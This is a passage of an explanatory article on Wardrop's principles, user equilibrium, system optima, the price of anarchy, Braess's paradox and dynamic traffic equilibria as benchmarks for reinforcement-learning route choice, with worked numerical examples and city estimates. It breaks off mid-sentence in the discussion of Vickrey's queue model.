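# Wardrop's principles and dynamic user equilibrium as benchmarks for learned route choice

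## What do Wardrop's two principles say?

Wardrop's principles are two rules for how traffic divides among alternative routes in a congested road network. John Glen Wardrop, a mathematician at Britain's Road Research Laboratory, stated them in a paper presented to the Institution of Civil Engineers in January 1952. His first principle describes what transport researchers call user equilibrium, a state in which no driver can save time by changing route. His second describes what they call the system optimum, the state with the lowest average travel time. The two usually differ because drivers who pick the quickest route ignore the delay their car causes other drivers.

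*Wardrop Equilibria* (Correa and Stier-Moses, 2010) describes how transport planners use the equilibrium to predict commuters' choices when evaluating a new bridge or setting a toll. User equilibrium and system optimum have also become reference points in research on autonomous vehicles, which here means vehicles whose routes an algorithm chooses. For example, *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) defines both states, then describes training such vehicles to find routes through simulated versions of Ingolstadt and Provins.

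### Links, routes and travel times

A road network consists of links, which are stretches of road, and a route is a chain of links. An origin-destination pair is a start point and an end point that people travel between, and most pairs have several routes. Flow is the number of vehicles that pass along a link in a given time, such as an hour.

Each link has a link cost function, which gives the travel time on the link for a given amount of traffic. A route's travel time is the sum of the times on its links. *Routing Games* (Roughgarden, 2007) assumes only that these functions are continuous, never negative, and never fall as traffic rises. Routes can share links, so drivers may delay others who are going somewhere else.

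Wardrop had measurements from central London to support the idea that travel time rises with flow. As traffic grew, average speed while moving fell from the start on narrow streets, but on wider streets it changed little at first and then fell steadily. Wardrop (1952), in *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research*, fitted a formula to these data. It gives a speed of 24 miles per hour on a 30-foot street that is almost empty and 15 when the street carries about 700 vehicles an hour, so the time to travel a mile rises from two and a half minutes to four.

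### The text of 1952

Wardrop took up route choice because engineers, when judging a planned road, had difficulty estimating how much traffic it would draw from existing ones. They usually assumed a speed for the new road and then assigned every vehicle to the quickest route. But as drivers move to the new road, traffic slows there and speeds up on the roads they left, so the assumed speeds no longer hold. Wardrop wanted to know how traffic would distribute itself and whether that distribution would be the most efficient one.

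Wardrop offered two criteria on page 345. The first is that "the journey times on all the routes actually used are equal", while a single vehicle on any unused route would take longer. The second is that "the average journey time is a minimum". He thought the first "quite a likely one in practice", since traffic might be expected to settle into a state where no driver could save time by choosing a new route. He called the second the most efficient, in the sense that it minimises vehicle-hours, the total time all vehicles spend on the journey.

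Wardrop's first criterion requires every unused route to be slower than the used ones. Roughgarden and most later writers relax this slightly and require only that no unused route be faster, so an unused route can take exactly as long as the used ones at equilibrium. In symbols, if some traffic between an origin and a destination uses route *r*, and *q* is any other route between them, then *c*(*r*) ≤ *c*(*q*), where *c* is the travel time under the current traffic.

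Wardrop admitted that nobody had yet studied a road network in enough detail to apply the criteria in practice. He also noted that the state of the roads and the comfort of driving influence drivers and are hard to allow for. His one worked case was a hypothetical set of three parallel routes, each with a travel time that climbs ever more steeply as its flow nears a limit. Drivers start to use a slower route at a lower level of traffic under the second criterion than under the first. He described the saving in average time in this case as "not very great". He covered networks in a single short paragraph, where he suggested applying the same two criteria to the routes between any two points.

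The idea behind the two principles is older than Wardrop's work. In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou described how carts would divide between two roads until both were equally troublesome to drive, and how moving a few of them could leave traffic better off. Frank Knight restated the case in 1924 with trucks choosing between a broad but poor road and a narrow but good one. McDonald (2013) writes in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* that Pigou meant the roads to illustrate a point about industries with rising costs, and that transport economists applied the example to congestion only in the 1950s. Nagurney (2003), in *Influence of Beckmann, McGuire, and Winsten's Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, traces the names for the two states, "user-optimization" and "system-optimization", to a 1969 paper by Dafermos and Sparrow.

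### An example with two roads

Suppose 1,000 drivers travel each morning from the same suburb to the same town centre. They can use a wide road that always takes 20 minutes, or a narrow, more direct road that gets slower as it fills. If *x* drivers use the narrow road, it takes each of them 10 + *x*/50 minutes.

| Drivers on the narrow road | Minutes on the narrow road | Minutes on the wide road | Mean minutes, all drivers |
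|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 250 | 15 | 20 | 18.75 |
| 500 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 750 | 25 | 20 | 23.75 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 20 | 30 |

At user equilibrium, both roads must take the same time. Setting 10 + *x*/50 equal to 20 gives *x* = 500. Everyone then travels for 20 minutes, and nobody can do better by switching. The drivers would also need 20 minutes if the narrow road did not exist, so congestion has cancelled all the time it could save them.

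The system optimum is the split of drivers that minimizes their total travel time. The *x* drivers on the narrow road spend *x*(10 + *x*/50) minutes in total and the others spend 20(1,000 − *x*), which adds up to 20,000 − 10*x* + *x*²/50. This sum is smallest where its slope, −10 + *x*/25, is zero, which happens at *x* = 250. The narrow road then takes 15 minutes, the wide road still takes 20, and the mean is 18.75 minutes.

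But at the optimum, any one of the 750 drivers on the wide road could switch to the narrow road and arrive in 15.02 minutes, almost five minutes sooner. The switch would delay each of the 250 drivers already there by 0.02 minutes, a total of five minutes, which is slightly more than the switching driver saves. Economists use the term marginal cost for the total travel time that an extra driver adds, which is the driver's own time plus the delay to others. Drivers who consider only their own journey ignore the delay to others.

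Nobody in this example is worse off at the optimum than at the equilibrium, because the wide road takes 20 minutes however many drivers use it. If it slowed with traffic, its drivers could lose time for the benefit of the rest. Psarou and colleagues point out that a system optimum may require some travellers to accept less favourable routes.

### Nash equilibrium, and how much one driver counts

In game theory, route choice is a game because each person's result depends on what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no player gains by changing only their own choice. User equilibrium applies the same idea to traffic, but Wardrop's model treats traffic as a continuous stream in which each driver is too small to affect anyone's travel time. Roughgarden calls such games nonatomic, and uses "atomic" for games with a finite number of players who each affect travel times, as real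 and simulated vehicles do.

In the two-road example, Wardrop's condition and Nash equilibrium differ slightly. With 500 whole cars on the narrow road, no driver gains by switching, so Wardrop's state is also a Nash equilibrium. With 499, the narrow road takes 19.98 minutes and the wide road takes 20, so the times are unequal and Wardrop's condition fails. This is still a Nash equilibrium, because a driver who moved over from the wide road would raise the narrow road's time to exactly 20 minutes and gain nothing.

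The gap can be much wider with few players. Roughgarden gives a network with four drivers and two equilibria, whose total travel costs are 4 and 10. All equilibria of a nonatomic game, by contrast, have the same total cost. Roughgarden also describes a network that has no equilibrium when two players share it, one sends twice as much traffic as the other, and each must send all of its traffic along one route. At least one equilibrium always exists if all players control the same amount of traffic.

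Wardrop's model therefore needs some justification as an approximation. In *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games*, Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues (2020) prove that as the number of players grows and each one's share of the traffic shrinks to zero, the flows at every Nash equilibrium converge to those of a Wardrop equilibrium. In their example, drivers choose between two identical roads by tossing a fair coin, and the random split approaches half and half in the same limit. According to *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (2021), the number of players needed for convergence depends on the structure of the network and the cost functions, and may be very large.

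The number of cars on a road also varies somewhat however many potential drivers there are, because not all of them travel at the same moment. Cominetti and colleagues model this by letting each driver take part with a small probability. The number of cars then follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of many independent, individually unlikely events. The counts they show from a Dublin road on Thursday mornings over two years have roughly this shape. With an average of 500 cars, the standard deviation is about 22, so a benchmark of exactly 500 would be off by a few dozen cars on many ordinary mornings.

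### How selfish choices might lead to equilibrium

Wardrop expected traffic to settle because drivers leave a route when it becomes crowded. If 700 drivers take the narrow road, the trip takes 24 minutes, and some of them will try the wide road the next day. If only 300 take it, the trip takes 16 minutes, and some drivers will switch back. Both changes move the number of drivers on the narrow road towards 500. Correa and Stier-Moses describe the equilibrium as a steady state reached after successive adjustments.

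An equilibrium can exist without drivers ever reaching it. Roughgarden proves that every nonatomic game of this kind has an equilibrium, but the proof is about flows and doesn't model how drivers learn from day to day. Suppose that all 1,000 drivers read each evening which road was quicker and take that road the next morning. When they all choose the narrow road, it takes 30 minutes, so they all move to the wide one. The empty narrow road would now take 10 minutes, so they all go back. They can alternate like this forever and never reach the equilibrium, in which 500 drivers take each road.

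### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to collect more reward. In route choice, the action is a route and the reward is usually the negative of the travel time, so a shorter trip gives a higher reward. One round of the task is called an episode, which here represents one day of commuting. In the simulation software *RouteRL* (2025), each agent makes a single choice per day and the episode ends when the vehicles arrive. An agent that always took the route with the best record so far might never discover that another had become quicker, so it must sometimes try a different one, which is called exploration. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 overview, describes the trade-off between actions already known to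 be good and actions that may provide new information. Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025), in *URB*, observe that the way people learn their commute from day to day resembles this training loop. When many agents learn at once, however, the travel times that each is trying to learn keep shifting as the others change their routes.

### What "benchmark" can mean

Wardrop's two states are benchmarks in the sense that researchers compare learners' route choices with them. URB is a benchmark in another sense often used in machine learning, a set of test problems. Researchers compare learners' choices with Wardrop's states for three purposes.

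A Wardrop equilibrium can serve as a prediction of where drivers' learning will lead. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) explicitly assumes that this learning should guide the system towards such an equilibrium. Akman and colleagues expect the same after sufficient learning, but add that this relies on perfect rationality and knowledge of traffic conditions, which real drivers lack. If drivers don't reach the equilibrium, this may therefore be due more to those assumptions than to how the drivers learn.

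User equilibrium can also be used to test whether learning has finished. The usual measure is the relative gap, the share of total travel time that would disappear if every driver took the currently fastest route and travel times did not change. It is zero at user equilibrium. *Scalable and Reliable Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Assignment* (2025) also uses a gap of zero to mark the system optimum, but this works only if the gap is calculated with marginal costs. With ordinary travel times, the system optimum in the two-road example has a gap of 20 per cent.

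The remaining purpose is to judge efficiency. The system optimum has the lowest mean travel time possible for the same drivers on the same roads. The gap between it and user equilibrium is the time lost when each driver minimises their own travel time. The price of anarchy is the ratio of total travel time at the worst user equilibrium to total travel time at the system optimum.

These purposes can lead to opposite judgements of the same result. Suppose that learning agents in the two-road example end with 400 drivers on the narrow road, which then takes 18 minutes. The equilibrium prediction of 500 drivers was wrong. The relative gap is 6.25 per cent, so by that test the agents have not finished learning. But their mean travel time is 19.2 minutes, which is shorter than at equilibrium and nearly two thirds of the way from there to the optimum.

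## How are the two benchmarks calculated, and how far apart can they be?

In the two-road example, one equation was enough to find each benchmark. A city has thousands of routes that share links, so moving a few drivers in one district changes travel times in others. Planners must therefore find all the flows at once, which they do by solving a minimisation problem for each benchmark. The same mathematics gives an upper limit on how much longer drivers can travel at user equilibrium than at the system optimum, and researchers have estimated the actual difference for several cities.

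### The Beckmann formulation

Let *x*ₐ be the flow on link *a*, *t*ₐ(*x*ₐ) its link cost function and *c*(*r*) the travel time of route *r*. Flows are feasible if no route has a negative flow and the routes between each origin-destination pair carry all of that pair's trips. At user equilibrium, every route *r* that carries traffic satisfies *c*(*r*) ≤ *c*(*q*) for every other route *q* between the same origin and destination.

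In *Studies in the Economics of Transportation* (1956), the economists Martin Beckmann, Bartlett McGuire and Christopher Winsten started from the principle that "traffic follows shortest routes in terms of average cost", a passage that Boyce and Nagurney, in *In Memoriam*, quote. They showed that the flows which satisfy this principle are the feasible flows that minimise

*B* = Σₐ ∫ *t*ₐ(*z*) d*z*,

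where each integral runs from 0 to *x*ₐ. The integral is the area under the link's cost function up to the current flow. It equals the time drivers would spend on the link if they joined it one by one and each felt only the congestion from those who had joined before. *B* is therefore smaller than the total travel time on any link that slows with traffic.

The minimum satisfies Wardrop's first principle. Suppose that route *r* carries traffic and that route *q* joins the same two points. Moving a tiny flow δ from *r* to *q* raises the integral on each link of *q* by δ times the link's travel time and lowers it on each link of *r* by the same formula. The changes cancel on links that both routes share, and *B* changes by δ(*c*(*q*) − *c*(*r*)) in total. If *q* were faster, *B* would fall, so the original flows could not have been the minimum. Therefore, no driver has a faster route at the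 minimum.

Conversely, every user equilibrium minimises *B*. Link cost functions never fall as traffic rises, so *B* is convex and any local minimum is also the overall minimum. Flows that no such shift can improve must therefore minimise *B*. In the two-road example with *x* drivers on the narrow road, *B* = 10*x* + *x*²/100 + 20(1,000 − *x*). Its slope is −10 + *x*/50, which is zero at *x* = 500, as before.

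If every link gets strictly slower with each added car, only one set of link flows minimises *B*. If some links have constant travel times, several sets may minimise it, but each link's travel time is the same in all of them. Wang, Shao and Wu (2026) recall the short argument for this in *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games*. If two minimising sets put different flows on a link, then by convexity the link's cost function must be flat between those flows, so its travel time is the same in both.

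Route flows can differ even when link flows are unique. Suppose 100 drivers go from A to B on one of two identical links and then from B to C on one of two more, with 50 drivers on each link. There could be 25 drivers on each of the four routes, or 50 could take the first link both times and 50 the second both times. Link flows and travel times are the same in both cases, so both are equilibria. Comparisons of learners with an equilibrium should therefore use travel times or, where they are unique, link flows. A learner's route shares may differ greatly from those a planner's software produces without being any further from equilibrium.

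### Equal marginal costs

The system optimum minimises total travel time, *T* = Σₐ *x*ₐ*t*ₐ(*x*ₐ). A small extra flow on a link raises the link's contribution at the rate

*t*(*x*) + *x* *t*′(*x*),

where *t*′ is the slope of the cost function. This is the marginal cost, with the added driver's own time as the first term and the delay to others as the second. The argument about moving a tiny flow works again with marginal costs in place of travel times: at the optimum, all used routes between two points have the same marginal cost and no unused route has a lower one. Wang and colleagues add the condition that *x* *t*(*x*) must be convex, which is true of the cost functions in common use.

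The narrow road takes 10 + *x*/50 minutes, so its slope is 1/50 and its marginal cost is 10 + *x*/25. The wide road's marginal cost is always 20, because its drivers do not delay each other. The two marginal costs are equal at *x* = 250, as before. At user equilibrium, the narrow road has 500 drivers and a marginal cost of 30 minutes. Moving one of them to the wide road would save the others about ten minutes in total without changing that driver's own time.

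Replacing each cost function with its marginal cost therefore lets a program that finds user equilibria find system optima too. *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues, 2016) suggests that navigation apps could recommend socially optimal routes this way. A toll equal in value to *x* *t*′(*x*) would lead drivers who weigh tolls against time to choose those same routes.

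### How close is close enough?

Planners usually approach the minimum of *B* in steps. In the Frank–Wolfe method, which Correa and Stier-Moses describe as the traditional algorithm, a computer finds the fastest route for every origin-destination pair at current travel times and calculates what the flows would be if everyone took these routes. It then moves the current flows part of the way towards those flows, choosing the fraction that makes *B* smallest, and repeats the process with the new travel times.

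*Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) works through an example with 50 drivers and two routes, which take 10 + *x* and 20 + *x* minutes when *x* drivers use them. At the start, all 50 drivers are on the first route, so it takes 60 minutes and the empty second route takes 20. The first step of the calculation moves about 20 drivers to the second route, and the times become 40.47 and 39.53 minutes. After another step, the times differ by less than a second. The exact equilibrium has 30 drivers on the first route and 20 on the second.

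The relative gap shows how far such a calculation still has to go. If *S* is the total travel time when every driver is given the time of the currently fastest route, then

relative gap = (*T* − *S*) / *T*.

If 700 of the 1,000 drivers in the two-road example take the narrow road, it takes 24 minutes and the wide road takes 20, so *T* = 700 × 24 + 300 × 20 = 22,800 and *S* = 1,000 × 20 = 20,000. The relative gap is 2,800/22,800, or 12.3 per cent. The average excess cost, which is *T* − *S* per driver, is 2.8 minutes.

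*Computationally-Efficient Decomposition Heuristic for the Static Traffic Assignment Problem* (2022) and *A fresh look at symmetric traffic assignment and algorithm convergence* (2023) divide by *S* instead of *T*, as do many other papers. Their formula gives a gap of 14 per cent here. The textbook also divides by *S*, so its example starts with a gap of 2, whereas the definition above gives two thirds. The choice hardly matters near equilibrium, but it does matter when learning agents are far from equilibrium, as they can be early in training.

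A small gap does not guarantee that total travel time is close to its equilibrium value. Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, give an example, shown here with ten stages in a row. At each stage drivers choose between a link that always takes 1 unit of time and a link that takes *x*, where *x* is the share of drivers on it. At equilibrium everyone takes the variable link at every stage, and the trip takes 10 units. If the drivers are instead split into ten equal groups, and each group takes the fixed link at only one stage, different for each group, every variable link carries nine tenths of the drivers. Each trip then takes 9 × 0.9 + 1 = 9.1 units, while a driver who took only variable links would need 9. The relative gap is about 1.1 per cent, yet everyone's trip is 9 per cent shorter than at equilibrium.

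Cheng and Jiang also prove how large the effect can be when every driver's route takes at most a fraction ε longer than the fastest one and the cost functions are polynomials of degree *d*. For small ε, total travel time can be higher or lower than at equilibrium by a fraction of up to about √(*d*ε), which is about 10 per cent for linear functions and a tolerance of 1 per cent. On networks made only by joining links end to end or side by side, the possible change is smaller, of the order of ε, if the number of links on a route is fixed. These are worst cases, and the change may be much smaller on typical networks. Researchers who test learners should still report total travel time as well as the gap.

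### When drivers misjudge travel times

User equilibrium assumes that drivers know the travel times exactly. Stochastic user equilibrium drops this assumption. Each driver takes the route that seems fastest, but perceives its travel time with some random error, and at equilibrium no driver believes that switching would help. The most common version is the logit model, in which the share of drivers who choose route *r* is

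*P*(*r*) = e^(−θ*c*(*r*)) / Σ e^(−θ*c*(*q*)),

where the sum covers all routes *q* between the same two points. The parameter θ describes how sensitive drivers are to differences in travel time. At θ = 0 they spread evenly over the routes, and as θ grows the result approaches user equilibrium. Since travel times depend on the shares and the shares on travel times, the equilibrium is the set of flows at which the two agree.

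In the two-road example with 1,000 drivers, the logit model puts 500 on each road whatever θ is, as user equilibrium does, because the travel times are equal at that split. An experiment with 1,000 drivers therefore could not distinguish drivers who respond precisely to travel times from drivers who toss a coin. With 800 drivers, user equilibrium still has 500 on the narrow road, but the logit model with θ = 0.25 per minute puts about 450 there. The narrow road then takes 19 minutes and the wide road 20, and the relative gap is about 2 per cent. Learners that keep exploring at random may settle at a similar split, and more training would not bring the gap to zero.

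Correa and Stier-Moses trace these models to Robert Dial, who applied the logit formula to uncongested networks in 1971. Caroline Fisk extended it to congested networks in 1980 and found an equivalent minimisation problem. Fisk's objective is *B* plus a term that is smallest when drivers spread evenly over their routes. This term makes the route flows unique as well. The logit formula treats two routes that share nearly all their links as fully separate options, so it sends too many drivers to the shared links.

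### Braess's paradox

In 1968 Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can make every driver's trip longer. Suppose one unit of traffic travels from *s* to *t*, either through *v* or through *w*. The links from *s* to *v* and from *w* to *t* each take time *x*, where *x* is the share of traffic on that link. The links from *v* to *t* and from *s* to *w* always take 1. At equilibrium, half the drivers go each way, and every trip takes ½ + 1 = 1.5.

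Now someone builds a shortcut from *v* to *w* that takes no time. Drivers can then take the route *s*–*v*–*w*–*t*, which uses both variable links. While the old split lasts, each of these links takes ½ and the trip takes only 1, so drivers switch to it until everyone uses it. Then both variable links take 1 and the trip takes 2. An old route would also take 1 + 1 = 2, so nobody gains by switching back.

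The optimum is still 1.5. If a share *f* of drivers uses the shortcut and the rest split evenly between the old routes, the mean travel time is 1.5 + *f*²/2, which is lowest when nobody uses the shortcut. All three routes have a marginal cost of 2 at that point, so the marginal-cost condition holds too. The ratio of equilibrium to optimum is 2/1.5, or 4/3.

Braess's paradox also occurs in models of real streets. Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, modelled the main roads of parts of Boston, London and New York, and closed one link at a time. Most closures lengthened equilibrium travel times or left them unchanged, but closing any one of six links in Boston, seven in London or twelve in New York shortened them. Each test involved only one origin and one destination, and Youn and colleagues note that different links could be harmful for other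 trips.

### The worst case

The ratio of the two totals is the price of anarchy. Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed such a ratio in 1999, and Papadimitriou named it in 2001, according to *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019). In 2002 Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that it is at most 4/3 if every link cost function has the linear form *t*(*x*) = *kx* + *b*, with *k* and *b* not negative. This limit holds for every network and any number of origin-destination pairs. Braess's network with the shortcut reaches it, according to *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025).

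Correa and Stier-Moses give a short proof. Let *x* be the link flows at equilibrium and *y* those at the optimum, with each sum taken over all links.

1. At equilibrium every driver is on a fastest route. If link times stayed as they are, rearranging the drivers could not reduce the total, so Σ *x* *t*(*x*) ≤ Σ *y* *t*(*x*).
2. Each term on the right equals *y* *t*(*y*) + *y*(*t*(*x*) − *t*(*y*)). The first parts add up to the total travel time at the optimum.
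3. For a linear function, the second part is *ky*(*x* − *y*). It is largest when *y* is half of *x*, where it equals *kx*²/4. That is at most a quarter of *x* *t*(*x*).
4. The equilibrium total is therefore at most the optimal total plus a quarter of the equilibrium total. Three quarters of the equilibrium total is at most the optimal total, which gives the ratio 4/3.

The ratio of the mean travel time at equilibrium to that at the optimum can be larger when travel times rise more steeply with traffic. Suppose one unit of traffic can use two roads, one that always takes 1 and another that takes *x*ⁿ, where *x* is the traffic on it. Everyone uses the second road at equilibrium, and the mean time is 1. If *n* = 4, the optimum keeps about 67 per cent of drivers on that road, where the trip then takes 0.2, and the mean falls to about 0.47. The ratio is 2.15, and it grows without limit as *n*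 rises. Cheng and Jiang note that two parallel links are enough to reach the worst case for polynomials of a given degree, so no network with functions of degree 4 can exceed 2.15. Traffic engineers often use such a function, named after the US Bureau of Public Roads (BPR), which multiplies the time on an empty link by 1 + 0.15(*x*/capacity)⁴.

Total travel time at equilibrium is never more than the optimal total for twice as many drivers on the same roads, however steeply travel times rise with traffic. If travel time on each road is a linear function of its traffic, the bound holds with only 25 per cent more drivers.

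### Estimates for cities

If the ratio is ρ, perfect coordination would save a fraction 1 − 1/ρ of the equilibrium travel time. For a ratio of 4/3, this is a quarter.

Youn and colleagues reported some of the first estimates for real road networks. Their Boston model had 246 links, with lengths and numbers of lanes from Google Maps and a speed limit of 35 miles per hour everywhere. They calculated both states for varying volumes of traffic from Harvard Square to Boston Common. The ratio peaked at about 1.30, with 10,000 vehicles an hour. This means that coordination would save 23 per cent of drivers' travel time, although Youn and colleagues write that uncoordinated drivers waste 30 per cent of it. The ratio reached 1.24 for a single pair of places in London and 1.28 for a pair in New York. These are all peaks for a single stream of traffic. The cost function also raised flow to the tenth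 power instead of the usual fourth, so delays grew far more steeply near capacity.

Zhang and colleagues instead started from measured average speeds for every minute of 2012 on more than 13,000 road segments in Eastern Massachusetts. They converted the speeds into flows with a standard traffic model, estimated how many trips people made between each pair of places, and looked for the cost function under which the observed flows came closest to a Wardrop equilibrium. They then calculated the optimum. For the evening peak in April 2012, the ratio averaged about 1.5 on three highway networks of different sizes, and on some days it exceeded 2.2 on the medium-sized one. They stress that these are only estimates, since both the data and the models are inexact.

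Their ratio also differs from the usual price of anarchy because the total in the numerator comes from observed flows. If drivers were not at equilibrium on a given day, the ratio includes the time they lost as a result. Errors in the estimated number of trips also affect it.

Much lower figures come from Hoffmann, Bujak and colleagues (2025), in *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair by eliminating price-of-anarchy*. They calculated both states with BPR functions for five commonly used test networks. The last column is calculated from their totals.

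| Network | Minutes at user equilibrium | Minutes at system optimum | Ratio | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaheim | 1,322,588 | 1,304,584 | 1.01 | 1.4% |
| Barcelona | 1,297,794 | 1,268,541 | 1.02 | 2.3% |
| Berlin | 581,509 | 565,388 | 1.03 | 2.8% |
| Eastern Massachusetts | 28,183 | 27,325 | 1.03 | 3.0% |
| Sioux Falls | 7,480,157 | 7,194,761 | 1.04 | 3.8% |

The ratio for Eastern Massachusetts is 1.03 when Hoffmann and colleagues calculate the equilibrium and about 1.5 when Zhang and colleagues use observed flows. The two calculations also use different cost functions and demand, so we can't tell from these figures alone how much of the difference is due to drivers being out of equilibrium. The lower figure is more relevant for a comparison with learning agents in a simulation, because the researcher knows the simulation's demand and cost functions exactly.

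Modelling choices affect the ratio even within one network. In *When is selfish routing bad?*, Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2017) found a ratio of only 1.005 for Sioux Falls at its median traffic of about 360,000 trips an hour. They limited each of the 528 origin-destination pairs to its five shortest routes, which may explain part of the difference from 1.04. They also report a study of thousands of commuting students in Singapore, in which Monnot and colleagues arrived at an upper estimate of 1.11 to 1.22 for the ratio.

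All these ratios weight everyone's minutes equally. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a case study of Zurich to show that the same tolls can look much more or less efficient depending on how one compares costs between people. The total also doesn't show which travellers are worse off. In Barcelona, Hoffmann and colleagues found that 17.5 per cent of origin-destination pairs had longer average trips at the optimum than at equilibrium.

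### Why the ratio depends on traffic

The ratio changes with the number of drivers, even if the roads stay the same. In the two-road example, it is largest with 500 drivers, the number above which some drivers use the wide road at equilibrium.

| Drivers | Mean minutes at equilibrium | Mean minutes at optimum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14 | 14 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 20 | 17.5 | 1.14 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 18.75 | 1.07 |
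| 5,000 | 20 | 19.75 | 1.01 |

With 200 drivers, everyone takes the narrow road in both states. With 5,000, nearly everyone takes the wide road in both states, and the few hundred on the narrow road barely affect the mean.

Youn and colleagues give a more general explanation for linear cost functions. The optimum minimises the sum of *kx*² + *bx* over all links, and the equilibrium minimises the sum of ½*kx*² + *bx*. In very light traffic the squared terms are negligible, so the two sums are nearly the same. In very heavy traffic the squared terms dominate, so the first sum is about twice the second and nearly the same flows minimise both. The two solutions differ clearly only at intermediate volumes, where the time on an empty road and the delay from congestion are of similar size.

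Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues prove that the ratio tends to 1 as traffic becomes very light or very heavy, for all polynomial cost functions and every network, if each origin-destination pair keeps its share of the total traffic. In light traffic, the ratio is exactly 1 if each pair has a single fastest route when the roads are empty. They also construct an example in which the ratio stays above 1 at every traffic volume, using three parallel roads whose cost functions rise smoothly but at a rate that keeps oscillating. Wang and colleagues describe how the ratio rises and falls with demand between the two extremes, with kinks that can occur only where the set of routes in use changes.

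The result for heavy traffic depends on the static model, in which a link can carry any flow if drivers accept a longer travel time. On a real road, a queue limits how many cars get through and may block other links, so the result may not hold when queues change over time. The ratio can also approach 1 while the total time lost stays constant. In the two-road example, perfect coordination saves 1,250 minutes each morning whether there are 500 drivers or 5,000.

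These figures limit how much a learned router can improve on user equilibrium. In the Barcelona model, no choice of routes can cut total travel time by more than about 2.3 per cent from user equilibrium. A reported saving of 10 per cent there would mean that the starting traffic was not at equilibrium, though the saving could still be real and useful. With 700 of 1,000 drivers on the narrow road, the mean trip takes 22.8 minutes. Reaching user equilibrium would save 2.8 minutes, and going on to the system optimum would save only another 1.25.

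## What is an equilibrium when traffic changes through the day?

Wardrop and Beckmann described static models, in which traffic flows at a constant rate, so each link has one flow and one travel time. In a rush hour, queues build up and clear, so a driver who leaves home at 7:30 may have a much shorter trip than one who takes the same route at 8:00. Dynamic models follow traffic from minute to minute and use a version of Wardrop's first principle that compares only drivers who leave at the same time.

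### What the static model leaves out

A real bottleneck, unlike a link in the static model, lets only a limited number of vehicles through per minute. If more arrive, the rest wait, and the wait depends on how many vehicles have arrived since the queue began to form. The wait can therefore be long even when few vehicles are arriving, such as just after the peak.

The same flow can also occur at two very different speeds. Seo (2026), in *End-to-end differentiable network traffic simulation with dynamic route choice*, uses a common formula that relates flow to density, the number of vehicles per kilometre of road:

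flow = *uk* if *k* ≤ *k*₀, and *w*(κ − *k*) if *k* > *k*₀.

Here *k* is the density, *u* the speed on an open road, *k*₀ the density at which flow is largest, κ the density at which traffic stands still, and *w* the speed at which congestion spreads backwards. Suppose *u* is 60 kilometres per hour, the largest flow is 30 vehicles a minute, and κ is 150 vehicles per kilometre. A flow of 20 vehicles a minute could then mean 20 vehicles per kilometre at 60 kilometres per hour, or 70 vehicles per kilometre at about 17 kilometres per hour. A static cost function allows only one speed for that flow.

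Queues also take up space. When a queue fills its link, the vehicles behind it back up onto the upstream link. Engineers call this spillback, and it can delay drivers whose routes don't pass through the bottleneck. A static model with a separate cost function for each link keeps the delay on the overloaded link.

### The equilibrium condition

Suppose that we know how many drivers leave per minute between each origin and destination at every time *t*, and that drivers choose only their route. Let *h*(*r*, *t*) be the rate at which they set off on route *r* at time *t*, and *c*(*r*, *t*) the time their trip takes. In a dynamic user equilibrium, the following holds at every time *t* for any two routes *r* and *q* between the same points:

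if *h*(*r*, *t*) > 0, then *c*(*r*, *t*) ≤ *c*(*q*, *t*).

In a dynamic user equilibrium, trips between the same origin and destination take the same amount of time for all drivers who leave at the same time, and none of them could have saved time on another route. Drivers who leave later may have longer or shorter travel times.

Terry Friesz and colleagues wrote dynamic equilibrium as a variational inequality in *Variational inequality formulation of the dynamic network user equilibrium* (1993). Han, Eve and Friesz (2018), in *Computing dynamic user equilibria on large-scale networks*, build their software on the same theory. With fixed departure times, the inequality is

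Σ ∫ *c*(*r*, *t*) (*g*(*r*, *t*) − *h*(*r*, *t*)) d*t* ≥ 0.

The sum covers all routes, *c* is the travel time at the equilibrium *h*, and *g* is any other way to divide the same departures among the routes. If travel times stayed as they are at equilibrium, no reassignment of drivers would reduce the total travel time. The proof of the 4/3 limit on the price of anarchy starts from the same condition for static traffic. Friesz and colleagues also let drivers choose when to leave, whereas the condition above covers only route choice.

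This condition uses the travel times drivers experience. On a route with two links, the delay on the second link is the delay at the time the driver reaches it. A driver who enters the first link at time *t* leaves it at *T*₁(*t*) and reaches the end of the second at *T*₂(*T*₁(*t*)). To choose the fastest route, drivers must therefore know how long each queue will be when they reach it. Graf, Harks and Sering (2018), in *Dynamic Flows with Adaptive Route Choice*, report the usual defence of this assumption, that travellers learn good routes over several trips.

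### Network loading and Vickrey's queue

To test the condition, a researcher needs the travel times that result from given departures and routes, which are calculated by network loading. Graf, Harks and Schwarz (2025), in *Are System Optimal Dynamic Flows Implementable by Tolls?*, define network loading as a mapping from the rates at which drivers enter routes to the rates at which they enter links. The calculation is circular because when a driver reaches a link depends on delays earlier in the trip, which depend on when other drivers arrived. Han and colleagues note that no explicit formula gives the resulting route delays, so a program has to compute them numerically. The program needs rules for how vehicles move along links and through junctions.

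The economist William Vickrey proposed a simple rule for links in 1969. Each link has a travel time τ when it is empty and a capacity ν, the largest number of vehicles per minute that it can take. Vehicles that arrive faster than this wait in a queue at the start of the link and then drive along it in τ minutes. If *f*(*t*) is the rate at which vehicles arrive and *q*(*t*) the number in the queue, the queue changes at the rate

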